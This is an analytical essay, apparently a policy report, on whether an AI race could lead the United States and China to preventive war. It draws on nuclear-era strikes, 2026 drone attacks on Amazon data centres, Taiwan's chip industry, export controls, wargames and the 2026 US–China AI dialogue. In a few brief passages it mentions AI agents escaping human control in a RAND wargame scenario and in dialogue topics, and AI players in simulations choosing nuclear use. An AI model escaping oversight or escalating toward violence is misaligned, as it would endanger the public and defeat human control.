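President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave threat to the rest of Asia, and his officials studied sabotage, air strikes and raids by Nationalist forces from Taiwan. In July 1963 he asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help to stop the Chinese programme or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American analysts could see the test site in satellite photographs, but they expected a plutonium bomb and underestimated China's progress with enriched uranium. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal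 would not change the balance of power much. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers said they would rather let the test happen than attack without provocation, and China tested its bomb a month later.

By 1969 China had a few nuclear weapons and limited means of delivering them. That March its troops fought Soviet soldiers over an island in the Ussuri river, and Moscow faced a hostile neighbour whose arsenal would only grow. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders were seriously considering a strike or only wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave the capital that October, and border talks began. But China kept its nuclear programme, and its fear of the Soviet Union helped push it towards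 the United States.

Israel's two raids had different results. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. International inspectors had access to the site, however, and experts still disagree about how useful it would have been for weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi documents and interviewed Iraqi scientists, found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

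In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. Israel stayed silent about the raid for years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to deny any loss and not retaliate. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor.

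By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, although American intelligence agencies had judged in March that it was not building a bomb. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and commanders, and the United States then bombed three of the sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. Official American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that new American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026. By July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to be retaliating for American strikes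 on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin.

These cases support RAND's low estimate of the likelihood of war between the United States and China. Nuclear powers attacked only much weaker countries that had no nuclear weapons. They left the Soviet Union and China alone, even before either had a bomb, because both had large armies and an attack might not have worked.

The attacks that did take place suggest that bombing mostly delays a nuclear programme. Syria's programme seems to have ended, but it depended on a single reactor and on foreign help. Iraq still had its scientists after the 1981 attack, and it hid their later work. An AI programme is probably more like Iraq's, since its knowledge would survive a raid, although advanced chips are hard to replace.

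The evidence problem would be worse for AI. A reactor or a test site is recognisable, but Bush still wanted proof of a weapons programme. A president considering a strike on a Chinese data centre would see a building that might be used to train a dangerous model, run office software or both. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

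But history may understate the danger. American officials could assume in 1964 that the United States would remain far stronger than a China with a few bombs, but no government could assume the same about a rival whose superintelligence did everything its backers expect. Leaders have run much greater risks when they thought the stakes justified it. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Even so, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that several advisers wanted, and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

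The six cases are less informative about an attack by a lagging state, because in all of them the stronger side was considering force. Stalin's response to the American nuclear monopoly is a better guide. He stole what he could and built his own bomb as fast as possible, though he also had no good way to attack the United States. Japan in 1941 is a worrying counterexample from before the nuclear age, since it attacked a stronger country knowing that American shipyards would soon leave its navy far behind.

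### Data centres in the Iran war

Until 2026 there was no confirmed case of a state attacking a large commercial data centre in war. On 1 March, the day after the strikes that killed Khamenei, Iranian drones damaged three centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) includes the company's statement that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another damaged the third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) confirms the damage in both countries and adds that Iran was also hitting airports, ports and residential areas.

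Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that all three data centres went offline and that the outages affected banking and payments. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that one can keep working if another fails, but the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The same article cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as saying that this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale provider, one of the largest cloud companies.

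Iran's gains are less clear. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but that the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on the company's status page.

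The March strikes show that a state at war will attack commercial computing, that drones can disable it, and that nearby backup sites can fail together. They are much weaker evidence about preventive war. Iran was retaliating against countries that had already attacked it, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from building AGI. The data centres were also in the Gulf, within easy range of Iranian drones. A strike on one in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be harder and far more provocative.

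In one respect, the episode does make a limited attack over AI seem more likely. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, damaged an American company's property without starting a nuclear war. A government might conclude that a strike on computers would stay contained, particularly if they were outside the owner's home territory. Drawing that conclusion from a war between such unequal opponents would be risky.

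### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The strongest restraint on attacking China or the United States is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear forces that survive an attack. Both countries put missiles on submarines and in other places where an enemy would struggle to destroy them all. If AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate, the AI's owner would come much closer to a decisive strategic advantage, and the lessons of nuclear history might no longer apply.

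Aschenbrenner and, separately, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are among those who take seriously the possibility that AI could let a state disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. AI might combine data from many sensors to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that a first strike could destroy nearly all of them. It might also help build a missile defence that stopped any surviving missiles.

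Fearon doubts that AGI could do either reliably. In his chapter for the Perry World House collection, he argues that the tasks are too complex and that nobody could test such an attack under real conditions first. The defender could also use decoys, move its forces at random, keep its command computers off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. He concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

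Suppose a defender has 200 warheads, and an attacker destroys 95% of them before launch and intercepts 90% of the rest. Each warhead then has a 0.5% chance of getting through, so on average one arrives. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that none arrives is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 95% sure that none arrives, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance to about 1 in 3,900, for instance by destroying 99% before launch and intercepting more than 97% of the rest.

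In reality, failures would cluster, because one missed submarine carries many warheads and a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. The attacker also wouldn't know its success rates in advance. But as Patell and Guest point out, the attacker only has to reduce the expected damage to a level it can tolerate, and a ruthless government might tolerate a great deal. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so its leaders would have reason to worry first.

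Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt, including that AGI could make nuclear forces harder to destroy in some respects and that espionage might soon erase any lead. But they also suggest that people trying to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm them may be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against ruling out such a capability, but it gives an attacker no assurance of success, which a government about to start a nuclear war would presumably want. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks their exact nature is uncertain.

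The dispute affects RAND's two kinds of attack differently. A lagging state that struck before its rival reached AGI would face intact nuclear forces, whoever is right. A state defending its monopoly might believe that its AGI had already made the other side's weapons useless. If Fearon is right and leaders know it, a monopoly is less valuable and more dangerous to defend by force. If he is wrong, or if a confident AI system persuades its owners that he is, the state with the monopoly, which is the more likely attacker, loses its main restraint.

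Mistaken fear on the other side could be dangerous too. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

A frightened government can build more warheads, hide them better or put more submarines to sea, any of which would usually be safer than attacking a nuclear power. But these measures take years. If leaders thought they had only weeks, they might instead raise their forces' alert level or prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack, and a false alarm could then start the war both sides were trying to avoid.

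## Taiwan, advanced chips and military automation: how a race could worsen a crisis

The AI race could lead to war even if nobody decides to attack an AI project. China claims Taiwan and the United States supplies the island with weapons, so the two countries could fight there for reasons much older than AI. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, partly because so many of the world's advanced chips come from the island.

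### How much of the supply passes through Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026). Taiwan's share of AI chips may be even higher. The Taipei Times (2026) cites a report that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors. TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market, which includes less advanced chips, is lower at 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

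TSMC now also makes Blackwell processors in Arizona, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* explains that TSMC sends every chip it makes in the United States to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. Packaging seems to have limited AI chip production more than processor manufacturing did. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's capacity for the most important kind of packaging, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processors. The first AI chips that never have to leave the United States should arrive around 2028 or 2029, if the new plants open on time.

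Losing Taiwan's chip factories would be a severe economic shock even if AI were only a valuable commercial technology. If leaders think AI will be decisive, they will also expect the factories to help determine which country dominates the other, which gives both governments reason to take greater risks over the island.

A compromise would also be harder to reach. Fearon's 1995 article argues that a state can't safely concede part of something that is itself a source of military strength, such as strategic territory, because its opponent could use the added strength to demand the rest. One of his examples is Finland, which refused Soviet demands for territory in 1939, partly because it feared what Stalin would ask for next, and then had to fight the Soviet army.

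### Do the factories protect the island?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". An invasion would probably wreck factories that China's economy relies on and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield by tying American interests more closely to Taiwan's. In January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI-related industries.

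But some of that money will move production out of Taiwan. TSMC alone is investing $265 billion in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026), and the US government is pressing for more. Once the United States can make and package its own AI chips, it will have less to lose if Taiwan falls. For the few years until then, a Chinese government that wanted to cripple American AI could do so by attacking Taiwan.

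The shield also restrains China only while China has Taiwanese chips to lose. In the worked example at the start, waiting was worth 5.5 − 4.05q to a state that saw a probability q of becoming nearly powerless, on a scale where the whole prize was worth 10. Suppose China puts q at 0.5, and destroying Taiwan's factories would slow American AI enough to cut q to 0.2. That would be worth 4.05 × 0.3, or about 1.2, to China. If China would lose 1 from the war and another 0.8 from losing Taiwanese chips, the total loss of 1.8 would exceed the gain, and China should leave the factories alone. If export controls had already deprived it of those chips, it would lose only the 1 from the war, and destroying the factories would leave it better off.

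The numbers are invented, and a war over Taiwan could easily mean losing far more than a tenth of everything at stake. China isn't fully cut off, since the Congressional Research Service notes that American controls leave many Chinese firms unrestricted. Destroying the factories would leave American companies with the chips they already have, so the United States might keep its lead for years. The shield therefore seems to describe the present better, but it would weaken if the controls became much tighter and Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive.

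China would struggle to capture the factories intact, and they would soon need foreign machines, spare parts and software that it could not count on getting. China might find a blockade more tempting. Taiwan imports almost 98% of its energy and can store little of it, so a blockade could shut the factories down without damaging them, and China could lift it in return for concessions. The United States would then have to choose between running the blockade and losing its supply of AI chips. In April 2021, CNAS (2022) ran a game in which 30 participants from government, industry and civil society explored how China might gain control of the chip industry through pressure short of war.

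### Export controls and Beijing's response

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later to stop buyers from getting round them by combining many smaller chips. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the official reasons as China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. Evasion continued, and in 2024 the Chinese company Huawei reportedly used proxies to have TSMC make its AI chips.

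In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing requirements for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had once advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service.

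The department changed course on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can come to cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though American companies that file reports are exempt.

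The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, roughly an eighth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Without a licence, a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for ordinary business, but far too little to train a frontier model.

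China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but the state-run Global Times (2026) reported no countermeasures. Three days after the rule came out, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, where Xi urged the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid friction over chips. China may yet retaliate, since the two governments' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, but it first responded like a government with a trade grievance and showed no sign of desperation.

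### Does denying chips make war less likely?

The purpose of the controls affects how threatening they look. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes them, traces how American policymakers combined two aims, helping American companies to reach AGI and slowing China down. A Chinese official who might tolerate a rule meant to keep chips out of missiles would find the same rule more alarming as part of a plan to reach AGI first and keep China from catching up.

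Export controls may nevertheless make the country that imposes them less likely to attack. RAND's researchers think a state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker, and controls give such a state a way to protect its lead without using force.

In the worked example, a state gains from war if it would lose less than 4.05q − 0.5 by fighting, where q is the chance it sees that the other country's AI will leave it nearly powerless. Suppose that without controls each country puts q at 20%. Each would then fight only if it expected to lose less than about 0.31, or 3% of the prize. If controls lower the American estimate to 5% and raise the Chinese estimate to 30%, the United States would no longer gain even from a war in which it lost nothing, but China would fight if it expected to lose less than about 0.72, more than double its earlier limit.

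Much then depends on whether Chinese leaders expect their own chip industry to catch up before AI becomes decisive. If they do, they should wait, and controls that push Chinese companies to buy domestic chips might even strengthen that expectation. But if they expect an intelligence explosion within two years and a competitive chip industry in ten, every year of waiting leaves them weaker.

Japan's experience in 1941 shows how cutting off a rival's supplies can backfire. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil, and cut off the supply that summer in response to Japanese expansion. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and its naval leaders argued that any war had to start before the oil ran out. China's position is much less desperate, because its army and economy can run without Nvidia's best chips, it makes some AI chips itself, and it has nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Current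 chip controls probably add little to the risk of war. That risk would rise if the controls came to look permanent and complete while AI was visibly transforming American power.

### Faster weapons and shorter decisions

American planners want large numbers of unmanned weapons around Taiwan because they are cheaper and quicker to build than crewed ships and aircraft. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, has said he wants to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* describes a two-day wargame in November 2025 that tested long-range underwater drones. Players found the drones useful for surveillance and for attacks in narrow waters, but vulnerable in the shallow strait and not decisive. To stay hidden, the drones would have to operate autonomously and without communicating, so a government that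 agreed to a ceasefire might be unable to order them to stop.

Machines that act in seconds leave people less time to find out whether an incident was deliberate. If a malfunctioning drone sank a Chinese patrol boat, Beijing would see it as an American attack. Brookings describes how a technical failure like this could lead the country that was hit to retaliate, escalating the crisis.

Rendall and colleagues expect AI-generated data to flood officials during a crisis, and warn that outsiders could add convincing fakes. Officials might then rely on AI systems that enemies know how to manipulate. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will stay in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if a first strike killed its leaders, and a weaker state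 that was falling behind might be tempted to build a similar system.

The balance of power would also be harder to judge. Two drones can look identical in a satellite photograph while one runs much better software, and an overnight update could change what a whole fleet can do.

Automation could make some crises milder, since people may care less about losing a machine than about a sailor's death. RAND researchers explored this possibility in a war game that set a dominant China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all with autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), researcher Yuna Wong recalls that the machines escalated in ways the humans didn't expect and couldn't manage, and that the first human deaths raised tensions sharply.

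### What crisis games have found

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter fasterplease, describes the exercise with the most relevant results, RAND's "Cyber Surprise". In six sessions in 2025, RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the American president's top security advisers. In the scenario, they learned that China had an AI system that could find and repair software flaws, and that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks as a result. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and crippled systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatened its chip production.

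Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use what access they still had before they lost it. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in power. Yet they had no reliable intelligence about what the system could do or how American models compared. They also didn't know whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI that had escaped its control or a third party.

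This is the commitment problem in a crisis, although RAND wrote the sudden loss of access into the scenario, so the game can't show how often such a crisis would arise. Other RAND games had similar results. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour sessions, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which a Chinese influence campaign escalated to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure and players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond.

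RAND has also begun to play Breakwater, a game about when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers initial observations and hypotheses from the early rounds, but these are not enough to estimate how likely an attack would be.

Unlike these exercises, the one described in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) was mainly about a war for Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran the exercise, which began three weeks into a war in 2030 and included nuclear escalation by design. Keay and Peters conclude that early American reluctance to escalate led to a conventional defeat. A government that decided from this to escalate early would be more dangerous in a real crisis, and a single exercise is a poor reason to adopt that policy.

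Researchers have also let AI systems play the governments. Kenneth Payne found that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, reports a different result from a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players kept finding ways to avoid war, even after one side received new nuclear weapons, and used nuclear weapons only when that side was ordered to settle the dispute on its own terms. The study ran each of its three versions only a few times and changed more than one feature of Payne's design, so it doesn't claim to identify the cause. Still, it would be unwise to take advice in a crisis from a system whose willingness to use nuclear weapons might depend on how someone worded its goal.

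### What a halt would leave in place

A halt on frontier training would make a discovery like the one in "Cyber Surprise" less likely and weaken the fear that time is running out, but the quarrel over Taiwan would continue. Sacks and Stares warn in *The Next Taiwan Crisis* that fighting in the strait could even start with a dispute in the South or East China Sea or on the Korean peninsula.

Suppose the chance of a war over Taiwan is 2% a year, and the AI race accounts for a quarter of it. The risk over ten years would be about 18%, and a halt that removed the race's entire contribution would lower it to about 14%. The race's true share is unknown, but it would presumably grow if AI came to look decisive. A halt would therefore reduce the risk of war more if AI develops as the halt's supporters expect than if it advances slowly.

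Chips would keep much of their strategic value during a halt, because companies would need them to run existing models and the country with more of them could train a new model faster if the halt collapsed. China might therefore demand an end to export controls as part of the deal. If Washington agreed, it would help China prepare for a quick return to the race, but if it refused, China would have to accept a halt that left it behind whenever the race resumed.

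A halt would do least to limit military automation. Armies could spend years building existing models into drones, intelligence analysis and command systems, and engineers who could no longer work on larger models might be free to help them. Even if both governments fully complied with the halt, a crisis in the Taiwan Strait could be faster and more confusing with each year that passed.

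## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026: what the two governments believe and have agreed

A government will risk war over a rival's AI only if its leaders think the AI threatens them. Speeches are poor evidence of what leaders think, because leaders use them to influence voters, allies and one another. Plans, laws and military programmes are better evidence, although most have more than one possible explanation. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen and talked about AI each time, so there is now a fair amount of both kinds of evidence.

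Trump's administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The term covers AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two countries set up in September is not a negotiation about artificial superintelligence (ASI).

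### What Beijing seems to believe

Xi's main stated worry is that people could lose control of AI. At the White House on 24 September, he called on both countries to keep AI development "always under human control". An American official thought the remark reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi made a similar remark in Shenzhen in November, and in neither did he describe the United States as the danger.

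Chinese leaders talk about war with the United States, but not in connection with AI. After the May summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that Xi had asked whether the two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to end up at war. That is close to Fearon's subject. But *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) does not mention AI, and Wang called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. He also announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Arms-control experts use that phrase to mean that no nuclear power has reason to strike first, but Wang used it much more broadly, to include trade, limits on competition and respect for each other's "right to development".

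China's official plans for AI are ambitious but contain little about a race to superintelligence. The 2017 national plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for attention to AGI. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use, with targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected the first ASI to give its builder a decisive advantage would probably care more about having the best model than about spreading good ones through industry. But it could pursue both, and a secret project would not appear in a public plan. The plans are at least consistent with Rendall and colleagues' doubts that China is racing.

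The Chinese military wants AI for a more immediate purpose. It hopes to make decisions faster than its adversaries can, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This makes AI an important military tool, like computers and satellites, but it doesn't imply that whoever has the best AI can dominate everyone else.

Beijing has also treated American technology companies as possible instruments of their government. In July 2025, for example, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Officials may have raised the suspicion partly to push buyers towards Chinese chips. But if they sincerely think the companies already work for Washington, they may not see much difference between a race among private American companies and a national project.

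For now, Chinese commentary sounds confident. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. They expected tighter American controls but thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. State media have a duty to sound confident, so this is weak evidence of what Xi thinks in private, but if China does expect to catch up, it has a reason to wait.

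Analysts who think China would feel threatened by American ASI are mostly reasoning from China's interests. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed ASI, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. The figure is his own judgement about a future situation, and he expects Chinese leaders to become more aware of the stakes as AI improves. But he notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might also follow American progress accurately but misjudge its effects.

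Chinese leaders who held this belief would not attack unless they also thought such an ASI was likely and close. In the worked example at the start, even a war that did China no harm was worse than waiting if the chance of becoming nearly powerless was below about 12%. Beijing's public behaviour gives little sign that its leaders think the chance is that high.

### What Washington seems to believe

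American leaders talk about a race much more openly. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on 20 November (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Taken literally, this is the first premise of the argument for a halt. But Trump didn't explain what the winner would win, and much of what he says about AI concerns money. He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation unless it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

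Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with China, gives a reason closer to national security. He blames Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and thinks the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC. This is a security dilemma, since a Chinese official could use the same argument to justify catching up.

American policy is less consistent than the speeches. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Trump also wants to stop American companies from building data centres abroad. The administration has restricted China's access to advanced chips, but licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China remain legal. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a divided cabinet, in which Commerce Secretary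 Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips and Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump said he would sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

Trump's advisers seem to think that the United States is comfortably ahead of China in AI. They are arguing about whether to sell China AI hardware, which they would hardly be doing if they believed that Chinese AI might soon threaten America's survival. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent estimates that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind".

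So American officials expect to keep their lead, while Chinese commentators expect to catch up. Neither view gives a government much reason to attack today, but at least one of them is probably wrong. The motive for a preventive attack would become stronger if leaders suddenly discovered their mistake. If China caught up after the United States had reached AGI alone, the United States would be the state that RAND considers more likely to attack. If American AI pulled far ahead, China would be in the position of the lagging state described in *The Manhattan Trap*.

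### From Beijing to Washington

The two countries had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America rather than from the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

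Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 restarted the AI dialogue. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the summit could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, but on AI the summit produced only the agreement to hold talks.

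In July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that developing and governing AI should be a global effort (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026). A few days later, the Washington Examiner cited a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would meet to discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

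Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, where the American side proposed that each country notify the other of serious AI incidents. After the summit, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

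The two governments' accounts of the deal agree on substance but use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both countries would use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin on the deal, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Trump claimed that Xi had seemed to like the new term, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that Beijing has not confirmed this. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson says only that China respects the American choice.

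They disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

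Bessent's proposed topics include AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or other non-state groups. Both governments can discuss these freely because neither has to accuse the other of anything. Preventive war is harder to discuss because the danger is what one government might do with AI that works as intended.

### What an incident channel could do

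Commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who before the summit had expected a hotline, said its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it.

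The channel could still help with one problem from RAND's crisis games, working out who is behind a cyberattack. But a denial would be weak evidence, because a guilty government risks little by sending one. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that an attack from China is deliberate, and Beijing then sends a message blaming a runaway AI system. If an innocent government would send such a message 90% of the time and a guilty one 60% of the time, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls only to 40% (0.3/0.75).

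An early warning would be much more convincing. If Beijing reports the runaway system before it does any damage, the United States has time to defend itself, which a government planning an attack would rarely want. Suppose a deliberate attack and an accident were equally likely beforehand, and that a guilty government would send the warning 10% of the time and an innocent one 90% of the time. The chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to 0.05/0.5, or 10%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the two governments should agree on rules that require prompt notice. A telephone line that officials use only after the damage is done would be less valuable.

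One drawback of quick reporting is that a government that admits to losing control of a system also reveals what that system can do. The company or army unit responsible might hide the accident from its own leaders. Those leaders might also wait until they were sure of the facts, and by then the other side could have decided to retaliate.

### Shenzhen and the pledge on military decisions

On 10 November, Bessent set out his aims for the next summit. He said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

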